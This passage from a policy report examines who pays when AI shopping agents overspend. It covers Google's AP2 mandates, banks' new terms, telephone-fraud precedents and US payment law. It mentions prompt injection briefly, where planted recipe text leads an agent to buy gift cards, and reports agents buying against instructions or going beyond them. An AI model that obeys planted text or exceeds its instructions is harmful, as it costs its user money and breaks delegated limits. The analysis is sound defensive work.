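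Merchants can also refuse agents. United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may also reject legitimate purchases. A user whose substitute number keeps failing may be tempted to give the agent the real card, so needless refusals could make people less safe.

### How Google's Agent Payments Protocol works

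Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since passed further work on it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its passwordless sign-in standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The agent may draft the terms of a purchase, but a separate screen must show them to the user and obtain consent. Ordinary software, not a language model, must run that screen and do all the checking.

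AP2 uses two mandates: a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet or card network. If the user is present, both mandates describe a finished cart at its final price. If the user will be away, they contain conditions that a later cart must meet. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

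AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out how a purchase works when the user is away:

1. The agent turns the request into conditions and tells the user what it expects to buy.
2. The separate screen shows the conditions. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. Each contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the matching secret key.
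3. The agent later fills a cart. The merchant signs it, which fixes the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs a version of each mandate for that cart. Both include a hash, a short code calculated from the cart. If anyone changes the cart, the code no longer matches.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's conditions and issues a substitute card number.
6. The merchant checks the cart against the conditions on goods and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the number belongs to that cart.
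7. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

If the merchant or the credential provider cannot tell whether a purchase meets the conditions, it can bring the user back to approve it.

Each firm sees only part of the purchase. The merchant sees the goods and the conditions on them. The credential provider and the card network see the payee, the amount, the card and the hash, but they cannot tell from the hash what is in the cart. The issuer may receive the payment mandate and a signal that an agent was involved. This protects the user's privacy, but it means only the merchant checks the goods, and the merchant earns more from a bigger order.

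### What the record proves

If all the checks succeed, the record shows which conditions the user accepted, which cart the merchant offered and which payment went with it. That would settle a dispute over whether the merchant raised the price after the agent agreed to it, but it would not show whether the goods arrived.

AP2 also allows the AI company, instead of the user, to sign with its own key to vouch that the user agreed. The record is then only as reliable as the company's software and honesty. For expensive purchases, a rule could require a key that only the user controls. For other purchases, it could make the company prove that the user consented, as Canadian carriers must when someone other than the account holder lifts a cap.

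Even a perfect record of a purchase does not show whether the user wanted it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the AI company has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the task.

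A signed mandate would help here, because a merchant that required one would have refused the order. But a shop that accepts an existing login or a stored card would not have asked for one. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, lists competing payment protocols from Coinbase and from Stripe and Tempo, so some shops may never adopt Google's mandate format. It also notes that no court or regulator has tested this kind of record.

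Wagman's example is harder for a mandate to handle. A user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman wants mandates to record the user's priorities and when the agent must check with them, such as before buying anything nonrefundable.

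Some of these wishes are easy to turn into conditions. Software can check a travel date or a refund policy, and AP2 lets developers define new kinds of condition. A wish for a relaxing hotel is much harder to check. The agent also drafts the conditions, so it can misunderstand the request, and a user who skims the screen then signs the mistake. The AI company should keep the original request beside the signed conditions so that a reviewer can compare them.

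The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would address part of this. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would identify or develop standards for verifying what a user had delegated. As Fortune points out, the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the different firms' records.

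### A $200 weekly grocery mandate

Suppose a household wants an agent to spend up to $200 a week on groceries for four weeks. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, including a maximum for each payment, a set of allowed merchants, a frequency, a number of payments, a total budget and a range of dates. The household chooses one store, a maximum of $200 a payment, one payment a week, four payments and a total budget of $800.

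| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Buys the usual groceries for $168 | Goes through |
| Buys $6 of milk two days later | Blocked, second payment in a week |
| Places a $214 order the next week | Blocked, over $200 |
| Orders from another store | Blocked, merchant not allowed |
| Buys 30 bags of coffee at $6 each instead of three | Goes through at $180 |
| Buys $195 of the store's gift cards because of text planted in a recipe | Goes through |
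| Orders again in the fifth week | Blocked, mandate has ended |

The mandate limits the household's loss to $800. Without an end date or a cap on the number of payments or the total amount, the same weekly limit would allow $10,400 a year.

A substitute card number with a limit of $200 a week would have allowed the refused milk purchase, because the week's total would have been $174. A single four-week AP2 mandate cannot set a weekly total across several payments, because its budget covers the mandate's whole life. If the user let the agent pay at any time, it could spend the whole $800 in the first week. Four one-week mandates, each with a $200 budget and no limit on the number of payments, would solve this.

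Developers also need to check whether each limit is in cents or dollars. AP2 defines the maximum for each payment in cents, and a complete sample writes $200 as 20000. But the example for the total budget writes 1000.00, which looks like dollars. If a developer wrote a $200 budget as 20000 and the software read it as dollars, the agent would have a $20,000 budget. With the four one-week mandates, nothing else would limit the week's total.

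None of these limits stops the coffee or the gift cards, but a list of items would. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets the user name the acceptable products and the quantity of each, and the cart must match exactly. A list with three bags of coffee would block an order for 30. But the agent would then save the household little work. An order would also fail if a product had sold out and the user had not listed a replacement, and the user would need to sign a new list whenever the shopping changed.

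A lower limit does not help much either. If the usual shopping costs $140, a $150 limit reduces the largest possible weekly loss by a quarter but still lets through $140 of the wrong groceries. Conditions that flag unusual orders would be more useful. For example, the agent might have to ask before buying gift cards, more than twice the usual quantity of anything, or a single product costing over $40. The app could use ordinary software to check the merchant's signed cart against these conditions before letting the agent pay.

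US state law may discourage such checks. Klungness and colleagues warn that a platform that can pause or redirect payments under its own risk rules may need money transmission licences, even if it added the controls to prevent fraud. A tool that only carries out payments the user has already authorised is less likely to need a licence. Lawmakers could remove this obstacle by exempting firms that can refuse or delay a payment but cannot send the money anywhere else.

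### Notice before an automatic payment

A notice lets the user catch mistakes that the limits don't cover. The Reserve Bank of India's rules on recurring card payments combined notices with a cap. The customer authenticates when setting up the mandate, and the issuer must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each debit so that the customer can refuse it. Any debit above a set amount needs fresh authentication. The central bank raised that amount from ₹5,000 to ₹15,000 (then about $190) in June 2022, and to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund payments and credit card bills in December 2023.

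Regulation E's ten-day notice gives more warning but has no cap, so India's combination of notice and cap is a better model for a grocery mandate. The agent could prepare the order a day before delivery, so the household could see 30 bags of coffee on the list and cancel them. The notice should show the goods as well as the total, because a $180 total looks normal for a week's shopping.

A 24-hour wait doesn't work when speed matters. Another of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. The tickets might be gone by the next day, so the user has to rely on a price limit, an exact description of the seats and an early expiry date. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends limiting how long mandates last and notifying users even when the agent acts alone. A law could make both mandatory, and could require a waiting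 period for goods that will still be available the next day.

### The banks that block outside agents

While payment firms were adding limits to cards, several large American banks ruled out the least restricted method, which is to let outside agents move customers' money. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said in one week in October 2026 that they did not allow it, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Meta had launched its personal assistant, Muse, the month before.

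*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports the banks' reasons. Citi said its policy protects customers' accounts and information. Bank of America wants to settle who is liable for payments an AI system authorises, and it believes a person should approve money leaving an account. It also worries that customers may be unable to trace money an agent has moved. JPMorgan warned of thousands of "rogue agents" and is blocking outside agents until its own protective tools are ready.

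Banks blocked agents mostly as a precaution, with limited evidence of trouble. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, relays an Axios report that agents had appeared to go beyond their instructions, for instance by contacting customer service. Morgan Stanley banned all third-party access but said it had no evidence of rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocked few agents, because not many people used them for their finances yet, and that it wanted control over "authentication and the experience". Banks are also rewriting their terms to ban agents, which may affect who bears a loss.

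Critics have reason to suspect that banks also want to protect their low-interest deposits. A typical American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move spare cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, that is $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. Lenders have told regulators that agents could drain these deposits, and JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' cash.

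Banks probably have both motives. The liability question is unsettled, and an agent with a bank login can do more harm than one with a limited card. But a bank concerned only with safety would have no reason to stop an agent from preparing a transfer for the customer to approve in the bank's own app. Bank of America's stated condition that a person approve the payment would allow this. If a bank lets its own agent prepare such transfers but blocks outside agents from doing so, it is probably protecting its deposits. A regulator could test for this by asking each bank which transfers it permits its own agent to make.

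Giving an agent read-only access avoids much of the danger. Citi still lets customers share account information with certain outside providers, and banks have long allowed budgeting programs such as Quicken to connect. An agent that can only read an account can warn of an overdraft, find a forgotten subscription or point out a better savings rate. A hijacked agent could still leak the customer's financial details, so the customer should be able to choose which accounts the agent sees and revoke its access at any time.

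For most households, it makes sense to give an agent read-only access to the bank account and a limited card number for routine shopping, and to have the customer approve transfers. Rent and savings transfers happen only a few times a month, so approving them takes little time. A rule could require banks to accept transfers that an outside agent has prepared and the customer has approved, while letting banks refuse any agent that logs in with the customer's password.

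## Who paid for phone and app charges the account holder did not want

Spending limits let some bad payments through. The grocery mandate in the earlier example would still have let the agent buy $195 of gift cards after a stranger's planted text tricked it. Courts and regulators have divided similar losses since the early 1990s, when hackers, strangers and children ran up charges on other people's phone accounts. They did not always agree on who should pay, but their decisions mostly depended on who could have prevented the charge and who earned money from it.

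### Diallers on home computers

Around 2000, most home computers connected to the internet by making a phone call. A dialler was a program that made the computer call a premium-rate number, which costs more because part of the price goes to the company being called. Some diallers were an honest way to pay for a website, but others installed themselves secretly, and the owner found out from the phone bill. In an early warning, Telekom-Control GmbH, then Austria's telecoms regulator, told customers that virus scanners would not help because they were not designed to find diallers, and that network operators were not liable for the bills.

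On March 4, 2004, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) ruled that a phone company had to bear the loss from unwanted premium-rate charges. A teenager had downloaded a file that promised a faster connection, and the dialler inside it sent every later internet session through a premium number. Deleting the file did not undo the change. The phone company had demanded about €9,000 from the account holder, the teenager's parent. The court reasoned that the parent had no reason to look for a dialler, and that the phone company had to bear the risk of misuse because it earned money from premium calls.

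Several companies handled each premium call, and it was not obvious which one the customer owed. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 37/05* (2005) concerned a man billed €1,427 plus tax for premium connections he denied making knowingly. He paid under protest, then sued the intermediary that had carried the calls from his phone company's network to the premium services. He could not prove that a dialler was responsible, and the appeal court held that against him.

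The Bundesgerichtshof ordered the intermediary to refund the customer because he had no contract with it. Ordinary callers do not know that such companies exist, so dialling a number is not an offer to do business with them. The intermediary could seek payment from the companies it worked for. It could not keep the customer's payment by arguing that it had already passed the money on, because it had accepted it without objection when he paid under protest.

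An agent that hands work to other services can create a similar chain. A user who has never heard of one of those services would have a good argument against paying it. The argument is much weaker if the user gave the agent an API key for that service, because the user then has an account there.

Austrian courts reached a similar result by asking who had agreed to buy. The OGH, Austria's Supreme Court, treated the account holder's contract with the phone company as separate from the contract with the premium service, which is made by whoever uses the phone. It held that letting someone use a phone line does not in itself authorise them to buy premium services in the account holder's name. In *RS OGH 2007/10/4 21R232/07m* (2007), the regional court LG St. Pölten ruled that a mobile phone owner did not have to pay for premium services after a dialler had repeatedly connected the phone to the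 internet. The owner could neither see nor prevent the connections.

Companies often countered that a premium call was two products, the connection and the content, and that courts should judge each separately (Schwarz 2007). On that view, a customer might owe for the connection even if the content was a fraud. An AI company could similarly argue that a customer owes for the tokens an agent used, even if the agent's purchase was a mistake.

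### The German law against diallers

Germany also passed a law, which took effect in August 2003. The version that a parliamentary committee approved (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Arbeit*, 2003) capped premium calls at €2 a minute, down from €3 in the government's draft, or €30 for a connection with a fixed price. Providers had to end any per-minute connection after an hour. Customers could exceed these limits only after identifying themselves, for which the regulator later required a PIN. Makers had to register each dialler with the regulator, and again whenever they changed the program.

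Sellers also had to state the price before charging began, and those who did not had no right to payment. This was probably the most useful rule for customers because it let them refuse to pay without proving fraud. According to lg2g.info's *Dialer-Fees Exceeding € 2 Are Illegal* (2006), courts in Plön and Kiel likewise ruled that customers did not have to pay for calls priced above the legal limits.

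The law cut off each connection after one hour but did not limit the month's total. At €2 a minute, a one-hour connection would cost €120, and a dialler that kept redialling for 24 hours could run up €2,880. A cap on each agent task would have the same gap if the agent could start new tasks by itself.

Dialler makers also looked for ways around the law, which covered only numbers beginning 0190 or 0900. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stärkung von Auskunfts- und Mehrwertdiensten durch Missbrauchsbekämpfung* (2004), the government said that the law had greatly improved consumer protection but that dishonest providers were trying other number ranges. Opposition members described numbers that looked like satellite phone numbers, cost €3 a minute and connected callers to an Italian company. The law did not cover premium text messages either, and some sellers planned to charge up to €50 for one.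 A new telecoms law in June 2004 therefore let the regulator act against the unlawful use of any number.

Austria was stricter, allowing diallers only on numbers beginning 0939, which customers had to switch on first, according to the regulator RTR. Customers did not switch them on, because hardly anyone wanted the service. RTR reports that the makers then set their diallers to call distant countries with expensive phone rates. Rules on agent spending could fail in the same way if they covered cards but not, for example, purchases charged to a phone bill.

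Austria also had a useful rule for bills still in dispute. RTR's *Streitschlichtungsbericht 2004* records that disputes rose from over 2,000 to over 4,700 that year, largely because of diallers. Customers who took a bill to the regulator did not have to pay the disputed part until the procedure ended, although the company could immediately demand the average of their last three bills. Under such a rule, someone whose AI bill jumped from $30 to $900 would pay $30 while the dispute lasted.

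### What customers had to do after a high bill

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Vertrag über die Bereitstellung eines Telefon- und Internetanschlusses* (2012) is about a router that ran up charges without any proven fraud. A customer paid €19.79 a month for 40 hours of internet use, with extra time charged separately. Then his router began staying online around the clock, reconnecting after the company's daily disconnection. His December 2009 bill was €290.94. The next seven bills totalled €4,375.86, and the company collected them by direct debit. He did not complain until July 2010.

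The court held that the customer had to take the precautions that a careful average customer would know about and could manage with reasonable effort. The company had to use software to spot such unusual use and warn him, if the technology was available at the time. A web page showing the running total was not enough, because a customer whose bills have been steady for years has no reason to check it.

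But the December bill was almost 15 times the usual amount, and once it arrived he had to act, for instance by unplugging the router. After that, he could no longer rely on the company's failure to warn him. He could recover at most the January bill of €653.85, and the lower court had to decide how much of it. His claims over the other six bills, about €3,700, failed.

### Hackers on company switchboards

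American courts were harsher on businesses. Many firms had a private switchboard with a remote access feature that let employees call in from outside and place long-distance calls at the firm's expense. Hackers who got into the system could do the same, which was one form of toll fraud, the theft of long-distance service. In a proceeding opened in 1993, the FCC explained that as customers gained control over their phone equipment, they also became targets for fraud that had previously hit the carriers.

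In *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Jiffy Lube International, Inc.* (1993), outsiders had made calls through the remote access feature of the phone system at Jiffy Lube, a chain of oil-change shops. The federal district court in Maryland held Jiffy Lube responsible for the charges because AT&T's tariff, the published terms that bound its customers, made them responsible for calls from their numbers, whoever placed them.

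In *AT&T Corp. v. Community Health Group* (1995), the court treated a health centre as AT&T's customer even though the centre had never ordered AT&T's long-distance service and had chosen another carrier. The centre said it had relied on outside contractors to protect its phone system. But the court reasoned that the centre controlled the system and had introduced no safeguards until it heard about the unusual calls. AT&T had no duty to prevent the fraud.

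These rulings gave the firms that controlled the switchboards a strong reason to secure them, but gave AT&T little reason to watch for fraud, even though AT&T could sometimes see it first. In another case, hackers ran up about $88,500 in charges on one company's account, and an AT&T employee alerted the company. AT&T staff first assured the company that it would not have to pay for the calls, but a month later AT&T told the company that it was responsible for its own security.

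Businesses were still objecting in 2001, when a company called GMRI argued before the FCC that the tariff wrongly put the risk of fraud on individual customers. But by then AT&T regarded the law as settled. In a news story copied to the Information Security News mailing list that year, AT&T reported 1,400 to 1,500 cases a year, worth $15 million, and said that most ended in a settlement. That is an average of about $10,000 a case, although the story also gives $90,000 as a typical loss.

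Not every court agreed. SecureLogix's *Firm Avoids a Toll Fraud Charge* (2014) describes a firm that refused to pay a $35,000 bill and won because its provider's security was inadequate. SecureLogix, which sells phone security, gives few details. The amount was probably in pounds, since the newspaper SecureLogix links to is English.

### Premium-rate calls in the United States

Americans reached premium services such as psychic lines by calling 900 numbers, and the charges appeared on their phone bills. After many complaints, Congress passed the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act in 1992. Under the FTC's rules, a call costing more than $2 had to begin with a message stating the price, and callers who hung up within three seconds after the message ended paid nothing. Phone companies had to let customers block 900 numbers and could not cut off ordinary phone service over unpaid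 premium calls.

Customers had 60 days to dispute a charge. The company that sent the bill had to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever came first, and could not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. But the FTC's definition of a billing error covered calls that were not made by the customer or from the customer's phone, so a parent whose child had called a 900 number from home needed another ground for a dispute. An AI agent's purchase would raise the same problem, because it comes from the user's own account.

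### Unauthorised charges on mobile bills

Mobile carriers later billed customers for other companies' services, typically $9.99 a month for horoscopes, ringtones or celebrity gossip by text message. Many customers had never ordered them. Regulators call billing for unordered services cramming. The sellers caused the charges, but the carriers added them to the bill and kept a share, which was 35% or more for AT&T, according to the FTC. The carriers could have stopped the practice by asking customers before adding a charge. They also had plenty of warning, since the FTC said AT&T alone received 1.3 million calls about such charges in 2011.

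Regulators therefore pursued the carriers as well as the sellers. AT&T agreed to pay $105 million in October 2014, including $80 million for refunds, and T-Mobile agreed to pay at least $90 million that December. In May 2015, Verizon settled for $90 million and Sprint for $68 million. The carriers also had to get customers' express consent before adding such charges. These settlements, which total at least $353 million, show that a company can end up paying for charges it merely passed on, though customers had to wait years and then claim their refunds.

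### Lost and stolen phones

British customers traditionally owed for every charge a thief ran up on their phone before they reported it missing. A thief could make expensive calls abroad or to premium numbers, so a few hours' delay could cost thousands of pounds. In 2013, the government announced that several carriers had agreed to limit customers' losses, and pointed to the £50 limit for stolen bank cards as a model. In 2015, the main carriers adopted a higher limit of £100, which protected only customers who reported the loss within 24 hours.

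The deadline encourages the owner to report the theft quickly, and the limit encourages the carrier to watch for strange calls. But a customer who discovers the theft after two days may still owe the whole bill. The limit was also a voluntary promise, like the American carriers' alerts.

### Children's purchases in apps

The closest precedents for shopping agents involve children playing games on a parent's phone or tablet. A child could buy virtual coins or gems with the parent's stored card, often without understanding that they cost real money. Apple asked for a password, but the FTC said Apple did not tell parents that entering it opened a 15-minute window for further purchases. Google's window lasted 30 minutes, and Amazon at first required no password at all. Each company kept 30% of the price.

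Apple agreed in January 2014 to refund at least $32.5 million, and Google agreed that September to refund at least $19 million. Amazon fought the FTC in court, but a federal judge ruled against it in April 2016. Both sides dropped their appeals a year later, leaving more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds. The FTC argued that parents could not reasonably avoid charges they did not know were possible, while the companies could have prevented them by asking for consent each time.

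In 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a mother did not have to pay about €1,250 for calls her 13-year-old had made to a premium number. The child had called 21 times from her landline to pay for extras in a game. The court treated this as a payment she had not authorised rather than as an ordinary phone charge.

When the FTC settled with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, for $245 million in 2022, it said Epic had locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Someone who disputes an agent's purchase might similarly fear losing the AI account they use for work.

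### Which agent losses these cases resemble

| Case | Who caused the charge | Who could have stopped it | Who profited | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialler | Maker of the program | Phone companies | Dialler maker, premium service, phone companies | Phone companies, where customers won in court |
| Router always online | Router, for unknown reasons | Provider by warning, customer after the first high bill | Provider | Customer, except perhaps for part of one bill |
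| Hacked switchboard | Hackers | Business, and sometimes the carrier | Hackers and carrier | Business |
| 900-number call | Caller, sometimes a child | Seller by stating the price, account holder by blocking | Seller and phone company | Account holder, unless a dispute succeeded |
| Mobile cramming | Outside seller | Carrier | Seller and carrier | Customers at first, then carriers through refunds |
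| Stolen phone | Thief | Owner by reporting, carrier by spotting odd calls | Thief and carrier | Owner up to £100 if quick, carrier the rest |
| In-app purchase | Child | App store | App maker and app store | App store, through refunds |

An agent hijacked by planted text is most like a computer with a dialler, because in both cases a stranger causes the charge through software that the owner cannot easily inspect. But the German court could place the loss on a phone company that earned money from premium calls. When a hijacked agent buys gift cards, the merchant may be honest, the thief may already have spent the cards, and the AI company has earned only the price of the tokens. The user has also deliberately given the agent power to buy, so the Austrian distinction between using a phone and buying with it does not decide who should bear the loss.

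An agent stuck in a loop is like the router that stayed online, and the division of duties in that case is sensible. But an agent can run up charges much faster. The router's owner had his warning after one bill of €290.94, an amount the $30-an-hour agent from the earlier examples could spend overnight. If the user's duty to act began only with the monthly bill, most of the damage would already be done, so the company's duty to warn matters much more with agents.

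A stolen API key is similar to a hacked switchboard in that the customer controls the key and the company supplies the service. But the switchboards belonged to businesses, which could hire someone to secure them, while a key may belong to a hobbyist. The British limit on liability for stolen phones would suit a hobbyist better, except for its 24-hour deadline. The owner of a stolen phone soon notices that it is gone, but a thief can copy a key and leave the original in place. The 24 hours would have to start when the owner learns of the misuse.

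When an agent buys the wrong thing without any interference, the best comparison is a child making purchases on a tablet, because in both cases the user's permission for one thing ends up covering another. But the agent's user asked it to shop, whereas the parents had not asked their children to, and an AI company that clearly explained the agent's powers would have a better defence than Apple had. Refunds are also harder, because a hotel may have turned away other guests, while a seller of virtual coins loses almost nothing by taking them back.

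Cramming is the closest parallel to an agent signing up for a subscription its user never wanted. But crammed customers had often done nothing that looked like consent to the charges, whereas an agent fills in a form and accepts the terms. The seller can therefore point to an order that looks valid, and the user has to show that the agent went beyond its instructions.

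## Who pays under current law when an agent overspends

Consumers often cannot get money back from a bank just by showing that an agent went beyond its instructions. American law protects people well against thieves but much less well against helpers they chose, and banks want AI agents to count as helpers. European law has no general exception for chosen helpers, and it includes a refund right for unexpectedly large charges. Both systems protect payments, but a bill for AI tokens is an ordinary contract debt, and no payment law limits how much the user can owe.

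### Bank accounts and debit cards in the United States

Regulation E, which contains the ten-day notice rule for varying debits, also limits how much a bank customer can lose to unauthorised transactions (payments the account holder did not permit), including debit card purchases. The limit depends on how quickly the customer reports a lost or stolen card, PIN or password (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*).

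| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows the problem | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus whatever the thief took after the 60 days |

Suppose a thief steals a customer's bank login from a shopping agent, and the customer learns of it on Monday. The thief takes $300 on Tuesday and $2,000 on Thursday. If the customer calls the bank on Wednesday, they owe at most $50. If they wait until Friday, they can owe $500, provided the bank shows that an earlier call would have prevented Thursday's transfer.

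Benton adds that a bank cannot raise these amounts even if the customer was careless, for instance by writing a PIN on the card. It cannot raise them by contract either. The card networks usually go further and promise, with some exclusions, that customers will pay nothing for unauthorised debit card purchases.

All of this applies only if the payment was unauthorised. Under Regulation E, that means a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority, and the consumer got no benefit from it. The last condition alone could exclude many agent mistakes. If an agent orders 30 bags of coffee instead of three, the bank can argue that the household benefited.

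The definition also excludes payments by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. The regulation's official interpretation applies this exclusion to a relative or colleague who exceeds the permission given. If someone lends a friend a debit card for a $20 pizza and the friend also buys a $600 television, the cardholder is responsible for all $620. The reasoning is that the cardholder chose the friend and the bank could not have known about their agreement.

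### Whether an agent counts as a person

Lawyers disagree about whether the exception for a trusted friend extends to software. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, treats the question as largely settled in the banks' favour. In its view, customers who give their credentials to a human or an AI are responsible for what follows. But the lawyer John Lande warns, in a piece published by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), that agents could greatly increase banks' liability under Regulation E.

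Regulators have not settled who pays when an agent overspends. The examples in the official interpretation all involve people, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean article on American banks' new terms. As of November 2026, no court or regulator appeared to have tested the interpretation on an agent, and no US agency had publicly taken a position.

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so a customer could argue that the exception does not apply to an agent. But this argument could also help the bank, because a payment is unauthorised only if it comes from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is not a person, the bank can say that the consumer made the payment with a tool, much as someone pays through a web browser. State contract law also supports the bank's position. The Uniform Electronic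 Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows a program to make a binding contract for its user even if no human reviewed the terms.

The AI company is an organisation, so it counts as a person. If it runs the agent and holds the customer's login, the exception fits fairly well, and the customer is liable for what the agent does. If the customer runs the agent on their own computer, there may be no such company, and the bank would have to rely on the argument about tools.

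The bank therefore has the stronger case when an agent simply makes a mistake. Customers have better arguments in two other situations. In the first, the customer let the agent read the account but not move money. The official interpretation describes someone who received both access and authority to make transfers, so the customer can argue that the agent never had that authority. The bank would reply that the regulation itself mentions only access.

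The other situation is prompt injection, in which a stranger plants text that steers the agent. The stranger is certainly a person and had no authority to make the payment. Under the official interpretation, a payment is unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or login from the consumer by fraud or robbery. But an attacker who steers an agent may never see the login, so a court could decide either way. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act helps the consumer by making the bank prove that the payment was authorised.

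### Credit cards and purchases that went wrong

Regulation Z, which governs consumer credit, limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The cardholder owes nothing for unauthorised charges made after they report the problem. The limit does not rise to $500 if they report late.

The test for authority is broader, which helps the issuer. A charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone has apparent authority when the cardholder's behaviour gives others good reason to believe the person may use the card. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Regulation Z's official interpretation contains the same passage about relatives and colleagues.

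Regulation Z is more helpful to victims of prompt injection. Its interpretation covers both a person who stole the card by fraud and one who started the transaction by some other fraud. The second description fits an attacker who plants text in a recipe so that an agent buys $195 of gift cards. The household in the earlier example would therefore have a better argument if the agent had paid by credit card rather than debit card.

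Credit cards also offer a remedy when the charge was authorised. A cardholder can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to write to the issuer, which cannot collect the disputed amount while it investigates. If the cardholder wins, the usual result is a chargeback, which reverses the payment at the merchant's expense. Goodwin expects some people to use this route merely because they dislike what their agent chose. Merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their card processing, and small merchants have little power to pass the loss to the AI company by contract.

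But a merchant that delivered exactly what the agent ordered has a good defence. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight meeting all the user's stated conditions but leaving one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, but neither regulation decides whether the AI company must pay for the mistake. Courts would have to apply general contract and agency law to what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist.

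Companies are already using their terms to decide who pays. Robinhood, a stockbroking app, lets agents trade from a separate account with a spending limit and an off switch. Its terms make the customer bear "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Regulation E gives these customers little help, because it excludes most transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities.

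Business accounts also fall outside Regulation E. State commercial law lets a bank and a business agree on a reasonable security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss even if it did not authorise the payment. A self-employed plumber whose agent uses a business account would not be protected by the $50 and $500 limits on liability.

### The terms that banks adopted in November 2026

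Within a few weeks, several large banks wrote into their customer agreements who pays when an agent overspends. Citi (2026), which already barred outside agents from logging in, added a Section H that warns customers against using them and makes customers responsible for what they do. As 송 describes the section, Citi treats everything an agent does with the customer's login as approved by the customer. The customer is responsible even if the agent misunderstands an instruction or goes beyond it, and Citi has no duty to check.

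Under Section H, if the login leaks from the agent to a hacker, or to any other person or agent, Citi also treats what they do as approved, except where the law provides otherwise. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their credentials and had updated the agreement to make customers' responsibility clear.

PNC changed its terms on November 18. Citizens emailed its customers that week to warn them that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does. Both banks disclaim responsibility for outside agents to which customers have given access.

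Wells Fargo's updated online access agreement took effect on November 24. The bank's notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the agreement itself uses stronger language, treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" even if someone manipulated the agent's inputs. Customers must also keep proof that they withdrew an agent's access. The definition of an agent is broad enough to include a scheduled bookkeeping script.

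The previous version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective in May, already made customers responsible for their representatives' transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", but it defined a representative as a person. The November terms expressly name AI agents, so the bank no longer has to show that software counts as a person, at least under its contract. This may be why the bank changed the terms.

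### Whether the banks' terms hold up

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not allow a contract to waive a consumer's rights under it, so openly raising the $50 and $500 limits would be unlawful. The new terms instead classify payments as authorised, so that the limits never apply.

The banks' best argument is that a contract can grant authority, so customers who accept responsibility for everything their agent does have given it wide powers without waiving any rights. This is plausible for the agent's own mistakes, where Regulation E probably puts the loss on the customer anyway. It is much weaker for theft. If customers could authorise in advance whatever a thief does with a leaked login, any bank could add that term to its contract, and the legal limits on customers' liability would protect nobody.

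| What happens | Who pays under the banks' terms | Who pays under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misunderstands the user and pays too much | Customer | Probably the customer |
| Thief uses a login that leaked from the agent | Customer, under Citi's terms | Bank, above $50 or $500, if the customer reports in time |
| Planted text makes the agent pay a stranger | Customer, under Wells Fargo's terms | Unsettled |
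| Agent pays after the customer has told the bank to block it | Customer may have to prove that they withdrew access | Bank |

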